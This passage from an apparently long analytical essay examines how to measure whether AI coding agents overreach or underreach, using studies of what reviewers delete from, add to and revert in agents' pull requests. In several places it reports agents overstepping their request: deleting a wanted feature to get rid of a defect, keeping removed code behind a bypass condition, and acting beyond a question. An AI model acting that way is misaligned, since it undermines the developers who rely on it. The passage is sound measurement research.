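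Each additional condition leaves fewer matches. Only 31 of the 215 projects in the re-analysis contained both code written by Devin and code written by people. With so few projects, a comparison within projects could reliably detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13, so finding no difference there is very weak evidence that none exists.

A comparison with human pull requests also requires that people wrote them. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 pull requests labelled as human in AIDev and estimated that automation bots had opened 21.0% of them, and that another 5.5% showed signs of AI-written code or descriptions.

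Reviewers may also treat people's code and agents' code differently. They usually ask a colleague to fix code that needs work, so counting only the edits that reviewers type themselves could make people's code look better than agents' code. For both groups, the count should include revisions that the author made at a reviewer's request. Reviewers can also usually see when an agent wrote the code, and may check it more strictly or less carefully as a result. The 2020 translation study avoided this problem by having people edit human and machine translations without knowing which was which, but a researcher working from GitHub's records can't hide the author after the fact.

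## What reviewers remove from agents' pull requests

Whole functions rarely disappear from an agent's pull request between submission and merge. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe and colleagues tracked 12,343 agent-written methods in 1,664 merged pull requests from 197 Python projects. By the merge, 323 of them (2.6%) were gone.

The figure is low partly because about three-quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, so nothing could disappear from them. The other 397 contained 3,257 of the methods, and 323 of those (9.9%) were gone by the merge. 6.0% disappeared individually, and 3.9% disappeared when somebody deleted the whole file. Deleting one file can remove dozens of methods, and Watanabe and colleagues don't report how many pull requests the 323 came from.

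The count starts when the agent opens the pull request, so it excludes code that Copilot adds after opening an empty pull request, even if a reviewer later deletes that code.

### Who deleted the methods

Comparing versions of the code shows that a method was deleted but not who deleted it, and Watanabe and colleagues didn't label the commits by author. Agents often keep working after they open a pull request and may delete a first attempt before anyone has looked at it.

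Reviewers may also ask the agent to remove a method. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most developer interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, such as enforcing or explaining a project's conventions. Setting aside any errors ActRef made in tracking moved methods, the share of methods that reviewers decided to remove is therefore at most 2.6% and could be much lower.

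Agents sometimes delete a wanted feature because it contains a fault. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests that each added a small, plausible feature to an open-source project. Many of the defects broke a project's own rules, for example by having a data module import code from the web interface. Claude Code then worked on each pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems and keep the change minimal.

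With Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models tested, the agent repaired the defects and kept the added files in 56 of 125 runs. In another 44 runs, it removed the defects but also deleted or emptied a file that the pull request had added, or reversed a rename that was the pull request's whole purpose. The agent did this in 31 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and in 13 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

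In a three-version comparison, deleting such a file would clearly look like undoing, as if the original author had overreached, when they had built a wanted feature with a mistake in it. Wynter's company sells a tool that prevents most of these removals, so it has an interest in showing that agents need one. The agents also couldn't compile the code or run tests, which may have made them more inclined to delete a file than repair it. Even so, the result shows that fairly recent models will remove a feature to get rid of a defect.

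### Traits of the deleted methods

Deleted methods tend to be longer than surviving ones. Watanabe and colleagues measured 23 features of each method when the pull request opened, excluding methods that were deleted along with their whole file. Eighteen features differed significantly between deleted and surviving methods. The largest differences were in the number of words in the method's name, the number of characters and the number of lines, all higher for deleted methods.

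A method's length doesn't show why somebody deleted it. A long method may contain work that nobody requested, but it also has more room for bugs and takes more effort to review. Watanabe and colleagues describe the deleted methods as redundant, but none of their 23 features measures redundancy, and they leave the search for duplicates of existing code to future work.

They also trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which methods would be deleted. Given one deleted and one surviving method, it ranked the deleted one as more likely to be deleted 87.1% of the time (an AUC of 0.871). It found 82.5% of the deleted methods, but only 4.9% of the methods it flagged were deleted.

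Both results are possible because deletion is so rare. Of 1,000 methods, about 16 would be deleted individually. The model would flag about 270, including 13 of those 16. Its precision is therefore about 5%, compared with 1.5% for flagging methods at random, so it helps a reviewer decide where to look first. It can't identify surplus code, because about 19 of every 20 methods it flags are kept.

The model may perform worse on new pull requests than it did in testing. Watanabe and colleagues repeatedly trained it on nine-tenths of the methods and had it predict the rest, but they don't mention keeping methods from the same pull request together. If a reviewer deleted ten similar methods at once, the model could have trained on nine of them, making the tenth easier to predict.

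For comparison, Watanabe and colleagues gave each method's code to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which found only 2.6% of the deleted methods. One method it missed copied a list of records, converted a date in each and added a region. GPT-4o predicted that this method would survive because it was readable, had clear names and did not alter its input. The researchers concluded that language models confuse the quality of code with whether the system needs it.

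The example fits the earlier distinction between overreach and bad code, since well-written code can still be unwanted. But nobody recorded why this method was deleted. It might have been unnecessary from the start, or a redesign might have made it so. Watanabe and colleagues list changed requirements, design decisions and consolidation with existing code among the possible reasons for a deletion. Consolidation may be fairly common, because agents often miss chances to reuse code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study by Huang and colleagues that found this in one Python project, crewAI. If a reviewer replaces an agent's new function with a call to an existing one, the reviewer is correcting how the agent did the requested job, not removing extra work.

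### Why commits get reverted

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier commit, and its message or the surrounding discussion may give a reason. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests. They analysed 500 reverting commits by hand and sorted the reasons into eight categories:

| Reason for the revert | Share |
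|---|---|
| Unintended side effects and overengineering | 22.33% |
| Functional incorrectness | 22.13% |
| Code quality | 17.71% |
| Dependency management | 12.47% |
| The other four categories together | 25.36% |

Oukay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with scope and context rather than with purely functional defects. The ranking of the top two categories gives little support for this, because side effects and overengineering appear to lead functional incorrectness by a single commit. The percentages match counts of 111, 110, 88 and 62 out of 497.

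The largest category also combines two problems, overengineering and side effects. Overengineering is overreach, because the change contains more than the task needed. A side effect may or may not be overreach. An agent asked to fix the sign-up page overreaches if it also rewrites the login page and breaks it. But if it edits only the sign-up page, and the login page stops working because it relied on the old behaviour, the agent has introduced a bug while staying within the request.

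These reverts count as review edits only if they happened before the merge. Oukay and colleagues describe the reverted changes as ones judged unsuitable "after integration", which suggests that the reverts came after the merge. However, they counted reverting commits that belong to pull requests, and their total of 86,315 commits is close to the 88,576 that Li and colleagues list in AIDev's table of commits linked to pull requests. Most of the reverts were therefore probably made on the pull request's own branch, before any merge. The main exception would be a pull request that an agent opened to revert merged code, which a person might have written.

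Agents probably decided on some of the reverts themselves. Oukay and colleagues say that agents authored the 86,315 commits, and an agent might revert its own commit after a failed test even if no reviewer objected. The reverts can also come from unmerged pull requests, unlike the methods in *What to Cut?*.

The share of pull requests with a revert ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. Oukay and colleagues interpret this as a difference in the agents' reliability, but it may partly reflect where the revisions happen. A Codex user can correct the agent's work in a private session and submit only the result. Copilot does much of its work on a pull request that is already open, so a change that is later undone appears there as a commit followed by a revert.

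*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports a revert rate of 1.1% for Claude Code's commits and 1.6% for human commits. These are shares of commits, so they can't be compared with the 2.66% of pull requests that contained a revert. People might give Claude Code easier tasks or check its work less closely, so its lower rate may not mean that it stays closer to its assignments.

### Deletions from documentation

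In 17 of the 119 files that Yamasaki and colleagues traced (14.3%), the next human commit deleted more lines than the agent had added. In 41 files (34.5%), it deleted none. Among the 102 files where deletions did not exceed the agent's additions, the median share of added lines that survived was 98.7% but the mean was 86.8%, so a few files lost much more than the rest.

These deletions may not have happened during review. Yamasaki and colleagues selected files in which a human commit followed an agent's commit, but they didn't require both commits to belong to the same pull request or the human commit to come before the merge. In their introduction, they ask whether people follow up on agents' documentation after it is integrated, which would make at least some of the deletions later maintenance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reports that people make almost nine in ten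 of the later commits that modify merged agent code. Deleting an installation step because a new release no longer needs it doesn't imply that the agent was wrong to write it.

The counts also omit human additions, so replacing 30 lines of an agent's text with 30 better ones would look the same as deleting them. Yamasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider additions or review discussions.

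Some documentation deletions even suggest that the agent did too little. In their study of Claude Code's pull requests, Watanabe and colleagues describe a revision that removed an outdated section on optional dependencies from an installation guide. The section should have been removed with the related code, but Claude had left it in.

### Completions that developers keep or discard

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) introduced DECODE, a dataset that follows 5,831 AI completions accepted by 1,141 developers. A completion is a piece of code that a model suggests at the cursor. An editor extension saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second, so researchers can see code being removed as it happens, including in intermediate edits that would never reach a commit.

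Liang and colleagues measured removal and addition separately:

```
code remaining = 1 − (removed + replaced characters) / length of the completion
code added     = added characters / length of the final code
```

Removal is a share of what the AI wrote and addition is a share of the final code, as with the undo and extension rates. The difference is that replacements reduce the code remaining but don't count as code added, so changing `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 10` leaves 92% of the completion and adds nothing. If a developer overwrote a completion with completely different code of the same length, the formulas would give 0% remaining and 0% added. Most of a rewrite therefore looks like removal, which would push a direction index based on these measures toward overreach.

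Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes of accepting them. Of their first edits, 21% removed the completion. When the first edit only customised the code, for example by renaming a variable, the next edit removed it 23% of the time. By the end, most completions were either largely intact or entirely gone. Developers also added little of their own, and in 36% of cases their additions made up less than 5% of the final code.

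Liang and colleagues' data cleaning probably exaggerates this all-or-nothing pattern. To ensure that each snapshot still showed the original completion, they kept it only if an automatic measure of code similarity scored it at least 0.68, or zero, so that complete removals would stay in. The filter could therefore exclude heavily rewritten completions while keeping deleted ones. About a third of the extracted snippets scored below the threshold, but the number of completions stayed similar, so the filter seems mainly to have dropped their later, more heavily edited versions.

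### Trimming and rejection

Deleting a whole completion looks more like rejecting it than trimming it. When the reviewer in the sign-up example deletes the logging call but keeps the email check, the kept code shows that the agent did something the reviewer wanted, and the logging call stands out as extra. When a developer deletes everything, there is no kept code to compare with the deletion. The completion may have contained a bug, solved the wrong problem, or differed from what the developer was about to type.

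For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a pull request that a maintainer closes without merging. Ehsani and colleagues found that excess is only one of many reasons for such rejections. The deleted methods in *What to Cut?* are better evidence of trimming because the project merged the rest of the pull request. But a merged pull request may contain little of the agent's work, since a reviewer might delete 95% of the agent's code, write a new solution on the same branch and merge that. A high undo rate together with a high extension rate suggests that the reviewer replaced the agent's attempt, so a study should report such pull requests separately.

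DECODE's rates also can't be applied to agents, because completions usually have no written request. Developers prompted 697 of them with a plain-language comment and the other 5,134 with code alone. When the model had only code, it had to guess what came next, and a wrong guess isn't overreach because there was no assignment to exceed. Completions are also short (the median is 97 characters), so a developer loses almost nothing by discarding one and trying again. Someone reviewing a pull request of several hundred lines has more reason to keep the useful parts.

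The person deciding what to delete is often different as well. A developer who deletes a completion was writing that code and knows what they intended. A reviewer may not have assigned the agent's task, and may delete something that the person who assigned it asked for. The most recent model in DECODE dates from February 2025, so the 31% describes code from much weaker models than those of late 2026.

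### How often a deletion means overreach

In these studies, only Oukay and colleagues sorted removals by cause. They attributed 198 of the 497 reverts (40%) to functional incorrectness or code quality, and neither appears to be a complaint that the agent did something unrequested. A researcher who counted every revert as overreach would therefore misclassify at least about 40% of them.

The category that includes overengineering accounts for 22% of the reverts, and some of those were for side effects. Dependency problems might add more cases, such as when an agent installed a library the task didn't need. Counting both categories in full gives 35%. The remaining quarter of the reverts could also contain some overreach, but most reverts probably had a cause other than overreach.

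Smaller deletions may have a different mix of causes than reverts. A revert discards a whole commit, which is a natural response to code that doesn't work. A reviewer who cuts one function and keeps the code around it has at least looked at the parts separately. Overreach is the most plausible explanation when the deleted code worked, nothing replaced it, and the reviewer kept the rest of the agent's change. The 20 retry lines in the timeout example would qualify if they worked. Comparing versions can show what the reviewer kept and whether anything replaced the deleted code. Determining whether the task needed that code requires a separate test, like those that *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) applies to agents' patches.

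Counts of deletions also leave out existing code that an agent removed and a reviewer restored. In these studies, only the counts of reverts would include such restorations, and only when somebody undid the agent's entire commit.

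## What reviewers add to agents' pull requests

Developers who edit an agent's pull request seem to add more lines than they delete. The main evidence comes from Cynthia and colleagues, who counted added and deleted lines in 6,819 accepted pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They compared core developers (roughly the most active fifth) with peripheral developers (everyone else).

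| Developers | Accepted pull requests | Edited | Average added | Average deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,060 | 300 (28.3%) | 55.4 | 38.2 |
| Peripheral | 5,759 | 1,353 (23.5%) | 40.4 | 24.5 |

Developers left 75.8% of the pull requests unchanged. Most edits to the rest were small, and edit size did not differ significantly between core and peripheral developers.

The paper's text calls these averages percentages, but the results table lists them without percent signs, and the matching chart plots lines of code. They are probably line counts, which would mean that a peripheral developer who edited a pull request added about 40 lines and deleted about 25 on average.

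If so, the average edit lengthened the pull request by 16 or 17 lines. This suggests underreach but doesn't prove it, because some of the added lines may restore old code that the agent had deleted. Under the three-version rule, the numbers of undone and extended lines would be equal if developers restored eight or nine more lines per edited pull request than they removed as leftovers. That would be a lot for a typical edit, but a single large revert can restore hundreds of lines and raise the average.

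The share of accepted pull requests that developers edited is also uncertain. The paper's methods section gives the number edited as 4,339, which would be 64% rather than 24%. The lower share is closer to Peralta and colleagues' hand count of reviewer commits.

### Reasons given in commit messages

Cynthia and colleagues also sorted 360 of the developers' commit messages by purpose. Peripheral developers most often fixed bugs or refactored (36.2% of their commits combined), while core developers most often refactored or improved documentation (38.5%). The mix of purposes did not differ significantly between the groups.

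A commit message describes what the developer did, but not whether the request had called for it. In one of the paper's cases, an agent gathered scattered logging code into a shared location. A reviewer noticed that the agent hadn't updated the version number, an omission that could have broken the code, and the developer added seven lines to fix it.

In the other case, the Copilot pull request mentioned earlier, a developer added 1,154 lines and deleted 1,126. The developer reverted one of Copilot's commits, fixed type errors, tidied the style, adjusted imports, translated text, and got the automated tests to pass. Most of this was repair, and repairing code in place adds about as many lines as it deletes. Yet a count of added lines would weight this pull request 165 times as heavily as the one with the missing version update.

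### Revisions to Claude Code's work and to people's

People's pull requests often need revision too. Watanabe and colleagues found that 54.9% of Claude Code's merged pull requests were not revised before merging, compared with 58.5% of human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 500 pull requests in each group, the data are also compatible with a true gap of nearly ten percentage points. Revised pull requests had a median of two further commits in both groups.

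To find out what the revisions were for, Watanabe and colleagues read all the later commits in the 214 revised Claude Code pull requests:

| Purpose of the revision | Share of revised pull requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 47.7% | Made the program stop when a file operation failed, instead of only warning |
| Documentation | 29.0% | Deleted an outdated section of an installation guide |
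| Refactoring | 27.1% | Moved duplicated start-up code into a shared module |
| Style | 23.4% | Removed unused imports |
| Housekeeping | 21.0% | Raised the version number for a new release |
| Tests | 16.4% | Tested the detection of graphics hardware |
| New features | 15.4% | Let a code review tool handle comments on several lines at once |
| Build settings | 14.0% | Updated a code checker that didn't work with a newer version of the Go language |

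Revisions involved automated checks in 7.0% of revised pull requests and performance in 1.4%. The shares for all kinds of revision add up to about 200% because the average revised pull request had two kinds. The labels are somewhat rough, since the two annotators initially agreed on only 64.1% of them and one of the two resolved the disagreements.

The table can't show whether Claude leaves out more than people do, because Watanabe and colleagues didn't label the revisions to human pull requests. It also doesn't separate additions from deletions, or reviewers' work from Claude's.

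### Which additions count as underreach

Whether an addition indicates underreach depends partly on how broadly one reads the request. A strict reading covers only the work the request names, while a broad reading also covers work that anyone familiar with the project would have understood to be part of the task.

| What the reviewer added | Underreach on a strict reading? | Underreach on a broad reading? |
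|---|---|---|
| Requested work that the agent left out | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to follow a convention the request didn't mention | No | Yes, if the agent could have discovered the convention |
| Tests and documentation | Only if the request asked for them | Yes, if the project normally expects them |
| Repairs to code that the agent got wrong | No | No |
| Something the reviewer decided they wanted later | No | No |

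**Requested work.** The missing password check in the earlier example counts on either reading, because the request named both fields. None of the studies of review edits reports how common such cases are. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, they would probably be among the new features, which were added to 33 of the revised pull requests, or 6.9% of all merged pull requests. That figure also includes features that nobody had asked for at the start.

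**Conventions.** Many projects expect contributors to raise the version number or follow certain formatting rules, and the person giving the agent a task may not think to mention this. In one case from Cynthia and colleagues, Copilot made a page remember which view the user had selected. The feature worked, but the code failed the project's formatting check, and a core developer reformatted it. Copilot could have discovered the rule by running the check.

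Other conventions are harder to discover. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* quotes a reviewer who suggested that an agent's documentation highlight a different existing function, because using that one was "the more common pattern". An agent could infer this only by seeing how people use both functions. A researcher who adopts a broad reading has to decide how much investigation to expect of the agent. Corrections like these also tend to replace the agent's code, so a count of additions would exclude many of them.

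Reviewers often add tests and documentation. Peralta and colleagues found that missing tests were a common reason for intervening. In a case from Cynthia and colleagues, an agent built a feature for controlling access to parts of a system, and a developer added 83 lines of explanation and examples. If the request was only to build the feature, the agent did everything it was strictly asked to do, though a broader reading of the request might include documentation.

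Agents don't seem to omit new tests more often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of them, from 391 Java projects up to April 2026. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, the odds of adding tests were about 1.5 times as high when an agent was involved. The comparison used the merged code, so reviewers may have written some of those tests.

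The same pull requests were less likely to modify existing tests, with odds about 0.7 times as high. This could be a real gap in agents' work. Milanese and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which three agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour. An agent that relies on failing tests to find its mistakes has no sign that these tests need updating.

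Reviewers' expectations about tests may also have changed as agents improved. Haque, Ingale and Csallner, in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, found that the share of agents' pull requests with tests rose from 31% to 52% over the period they studied. A reviewer who expects tests from an agent may be quicker to treat their absence as an omission.

Bug fixes are the most common kind of revision in Watanabe and colleagues' data, and they often add code. Some made Claude's code handle errors properly, for example by stopping the program instead of carrying on with damaged data. These fixes corrected faults rather than underreach, because Claude had attempted the job but done it badly.

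Faults and omissions are hard to tell apart, and researchers' categories don't always separate them. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 340 review comments and labelled 24.9% of core developers' comments and 18.3% of peripheral developers' as functional. Their definition of a functional defect covers both missing and wrong functions. One workable rule is to count an addition as a repair if the agent had already written code for that job, and as filling an omission if it had written none.

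Seeing a working version often gives people ideas for new features. In the code review tool from the table, Claude had built the basic function, and a later revision added support for commenting on several lines, with new settings, validation and tests. Watanabe and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents miss advanced features. But if the original request was only for the basic function, Claude hadn't missed anything and the reviewer had extended the assignment.

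The definition of underreach can affect the total more than any counting error. Under a strict definition, underreach affected at most 33 of the 214 revised pull requests, assuming that all the omitted work was labelled as new features. A broad definition might also include tests, documentation and housekeeping. Even if every one of those revisions added something the agent should have included, the total could be anywhere from 62 to 175, because the categories overlap by an unknown amount. A study should choose its definition before counting, or report results for both.

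### Why missing work is undercounted

Surplus code is easier to notice than missing code because it appears in the diff. In the sign-up example, the reviewer saw the logging call the agent had added, but to notice the missing password check, the reviewer had to remember the request or think through what the page needed.

Some omissions are visible only to someone who knows the rest of the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic matching missed many references. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project, which may mean that reviewers of larger projects have more to point out. The comments don't show how many omissions went unnoticed.

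Many pull requests also get little scrutiny. Duma and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. In the Java projects, the median pull request involving an agent was merged after 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the others. A quick look may be enough to spot an unwanted file but not to find the cases the tests miss.

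Reviewers who notice missing work may ask the agent to add it. Khelifi and colleagues found that people intervened in 52% of agents' pull requests and 84% of those written by humans. Of the interventions in agents' pull requests, 58% were guidance and 17% were direct changes to the code.

Agents often continue working after people step in. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) identifies 8,798 human interventions with agent work both before and after them, across 3,205 pull requests (an average of 2.7 each). If a reviewer asks Copilot to add a missing password check, the check appears in Copilot's next commit, and a researcher could mistake it for part of the original submission.

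These losses could make balanced errors look like overreach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents write 100 surplus pieces of code and leave out 100 requested ones. Reviewers notice 80 of the surplus pieces and delete 60 themselves. They notice only 50 of the missing pieces, add 25 themselves and ask the agent for the rest. That leaves 60 undoing edits and 25 extending ones by humans, for a direction index of 0.41, even though the agents did too much as often as too little. Repairs and new wishes push the index the other way because they add code that was never missing. The number of extending edits is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on underreach.

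A reviewer may also merge an incomplete change and leave the rest for later. This is often sensible, since a page that checks only the email field is better than one that crashes. Deleting surplus code is harder to postpone, because merging the change puts that code into the product.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired merged agent work. They found a confirmed fix within 30 days for 4.5% of the agents' pull requests. Within the same projects, agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of such a fix compared with human ones. The agent that opened the original pull request also opened the fix in 69.6% of cases. Pull requests that were revised more before the merge were more likely to need a later fix. Within a project, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds.

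The search behind the 4.5% covered only later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files, so the figure can't serve as a rate of postponed work. The search would miss a password check submitted as a new feature, or an update to a forgotten help page if the agent had never touched that page. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) looks more broadly at references to agents' pull requests. When people referred to one, they were building on it in 59% of cases. Presumably some were supplying what the agent had left out, and others were taking a next step they had always planned to do separately.

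## Why the same edit can be read either way

Comparing three versions of the code shows whether a reviewer undid or extended the agent's change, but not why. In the Copilot pull request discussed earlier, the developer reverted a commit because it "caused issues or was not needed", according to Cynthia and colleagues. A commit that caused issues may have been a faulty attempt at requested work, while one that nobody needed was probably overreach, but the revert would look the same in both cases.

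### When less code does more

Deleting a line can make a program do more, and adding one can make it do less. Suppose a website has this code for closing accounts:

```
if not user.is_admin: return "Access denied"
close_account(account)
```

If a reviewer deletes the check on the first line, the code gets shorter, but any user can now close an account. The three-version rule still works here, because the deletion counts as undoing if the agent added the check and as extending if the check was already there. Deleting a check the agent added is undoing even though the program now does more, because an unrequested restriction is overreach just as an unrequested feature is.

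The rule can fail when a reviewer restores old behaviour by writing new code. Suppose the request is to remind users who haven't confirmed their email address. The agent's code reminds everyone, so the reviewer adds the second line here:

```
def remind(user):
    if user.confirmed: return
    send_email(user, "Please confirm your address")
```

Neither earlier version had that line (001), so the edit counts as extending, which suggests that the agent did too little. But the line stops emails that nobody asked for, so the agent also did too much. Both descriptions fit the same mistake, which was leaving out a condition.

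One remedy is to apply the three digits to the program's behavior. For a confirmed user, the base version sends no reminder, the agent version sends one and the merged version sends none, which gives 010, an undoing edit. For an unconfirmed user the pattern is 011, so the reviewer kept the agent's change. This is much more work than counting lines, because someone has to run all three versions on well-chosen inputs.

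Lines and behaviour also diverge when an agent disables old code instead of deleting it. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, compared five models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks with the developers' own fixes. In 29.0% of the solutions that passed the tests, the model had kept code that the developers removed and added a condition to bypass it. For example, an agent that is supposed to stop a shop from rounding its prices might put the old rounding line under a new condition:

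```
if legacy_mode:
    price = round(price)
```

Suppose the reviewer deletes both lines. The agent made only one mistake, which was failing to remove the rounding. But if the diff ignores indentation, the condition is 010 (undone) and the rounding is 110 (extended), so the direction index is 0, as if the agent had overreached and underreached equally.

Newer models also leave old code in place. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, 34 tasks that involved a lot of deletion. Of the 86 attempts that passed the original tests, 29 still contained the code that the developers had removed. Some of these may be valid fixes, since a task doesn't always require removing the old code.

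### Wrong, unwanted or just different

A reviewer may delete code that somebody requested because the agent wrote it badly. Suppose an agent writes this payment code:

```
charge_card(order)
if timed_out: charge_card(order)
```

The second line, which retries a payment after a timeout, may charge a customer twice, because a payment can succeed even if the reply never arrives. The reviewer therefore deletes it. If the request was to retry payments that time out, the agent attempted the right task but did it wrong, and the merged code now lacks the requested retry. If the request was only to take payments, the reviewer removed a faulty feature that nobody had asked for.

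Only the request can settle whether deleted code was surplus, because a review comment such as "this charges people twice" could describe either surplus or requested code. Treating every deletion as overreach would be a serious error, since Oukay and colleagues traced many reverts to faulty or poor code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) likewise separates wrong fixes from irrelevant ones. Relevance was the most common category of reasons for rejection, while incorrect fixes made up 5.6% of the cases and unsuitable approaches 2.6%. However, the relevance category seems to include duplicates and abandoned pull requests, so it doesn't measure overreach.

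Replacements are even harder to classify. In the review comments that Cynthia and colleagues sampled, 18.2% of those by core developers proposed a different solution. One reviewer asked for `GetIncludedPlatforms` instead of `GetAllPlatforms` throughout a file. Judging by the names, the agent may have done too much by covering platforms that the project meant to leave out. If the reviewer had asked for the opposite swap, the agent might have covered too few. If both functions returned the same list, the reviewer only wanted the file to be consistent. Cynthia and colleagues give both consistency and correctness as reasons.

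The most useful check is whether the old and new code give different results for the cases in the request. Guessing the reviewer's intention from the edit alone is unreliable, even for recent models. Liang and colleagues showed models a developer's first edit to an AI completion and asked for the final code. On 15 invented problems, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1.

### What the request covered

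The wording of a request can change what a deletion means. Suppose an agent repairs a failing test and also adds this line, which fixes the version of a library that the project installs:

```
image-tools==4.2
```

A reviewer keeps the test an agent repaired but deletes the line it added to pin an older library version. If the request was "fix this test" and the test passes without the line, the agent overreached, because the line changes how the whole project is installed. If the request was "fix the build", choosing a library version was a reasonable part of the job, and the reviewer may have deleted the line because they decided to update the project's code to work with the newer library instead.

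If the test fails without the line, the change was necessary even under the narrow request. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) also raises this problem for explicit limits. An agent may find that it can't make the requested change without editing a file outside its assigned area. A list of permitted files is therefore good evidence of what the requester expected, but it doesn't prove that an edit to another file was unnecessary.

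"Why is this slow?" could be a question or a hint to speed the program up. Lim and Neo tested three models on such questions and treated any action beyond reading files as overeager. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took the questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model, though many developers might welcome the faster program. Lim and Neo had their AI judge flag a verdict as a "tough call" when an action was close to the limit of what the user had asked for. A study of review edits could also flag arguable cases and report its results with and without them.

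The goal can also change after the agent has finished. Suppose the request is to let users export reports as PDF and CSV files, and the agent writes:

```
export_pdf(report)
export_csv(report)
```

The reviewer deletes the second line. The agent did what it was asked, but the reviewer may have dropped CSV exports or moved them to another pull request. Or the project may already have had a function for CSV exports, which the reviewer called instead. A researcher should therefore compare the agent's code with the request as it stood when the agent wrote it, and search later issues and pull requests for the deleted feature.

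Reviewers can also expand the scope of a change. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents criticise one another's plans. One task was to add an option for extra header rows when writing a table. An AI reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the main agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line change failed the tests, while a 24-line version written without the review passed. The paper calls this scope creep. If a maintainer had deleted the new method, the deletion would have counted against the agent that wrote it, although the idea came from the reviewer. Someone could also argue that a program that writes extra header rows should be able to read them back.

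### Tests, guards and documentation

Projects differ in how many tests, guards and explanations they want. A guard is a check that stops code from running on bad data, such as this one:

```
if user is None: return
```

One reviewer might add this line because the agent forgot that `user` can be empty, and another might delete it because an earlier function already rules that out. Cynthia and colleagues describe a developer who added safety checks to an agent's code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that agents also write unnecessary checks. Its researchers removed blocks of agents' code that a task's tests didn't need, and found no change in behaviour for 11% of them, which were guards that did nothing or checks that repeated others.

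The same study suggests that this ambiguity affects a large share of agents' work. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the agents' extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation. All edits to test files counted as extra, because the benchmark provided no way to tell whether they were needed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, 58% of the extra edits were to code and 26% to tests.

Many of the added tests were useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the SWE-bench solutions, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. A maintainer might still delete a good test because it is slow or repeats another. The best guide is what the project normally merges when a person makes a similar change.

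The table lists the ambiguous edits and the fact that would usually decide each one.

| Edit seen | One reading | Another reading | Fact that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a permission check the agent added | The agent restricted access without a request | The check was requested but blocked the wrong people | Whether the request called for a limit on access |
| Adds an early return | The agent left out a condition | The agent's code acted on cases outside the request | What the base version did in those cases |
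| Deletes old code and the agent's new condition around it | The condition was surplus | The agent should have deleted the old code | Whether the request required the old behaviour to go |
| Deletes a payment retry | Nobody wanted retries | The retry was requested but faulty | Whether the request mentioned retries |
| Swaps one function call for another | The agent covered too much or too little | The reviewer preferred another method | Whether the results differ for the requested cases |
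| Deletes a fixed library version | Overreach under "fix this test" | A change of mind under "fix the build" | The request, and whether the test passes without the line |
| Deletes an export feature | Nobody had asked for it | The reviewer dropped or postponed it | The original request and later pull requests |
| Replaces a new function with an existing one | The agent added an unrequested feature | The agent did the requested job without reusing code | Whether the merged program still does that job |
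| Deletes tests, guards or documentation | They were surplus | They were part of the job but done badly | What the project merges with similar changes by people |

### Whether the errors cancel out

A researcher might accept that single edits are ambiguous but argue that, over thousands of edits, the mistakes in each direction cancel out. Medical researchers face the same problem because patients' records contain wrong diagnoses. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* gives a formula for the share of cases that faulty labels will show. In plain words, it is:

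```
observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate
```

The true share is the proportion of review edits that correct overreach. The hit rate is the proportion of those edits that are counted as overreach, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of all other review edits that are counted as overreach.

Suppose the hit rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 20%. If 10% of edits correct overreach, the observed share is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. False alarms outnumber misses because most edits don't correct overreach. At these rates, the two errors would cancel only if the true share were 50%. Collecting more edits wouldn't fix this. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study.

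Comparisons between agents are safer, provided the error rates are the same for both. The numbers below are invented.

| Agent | True share | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| B, if its code is often faulty | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |

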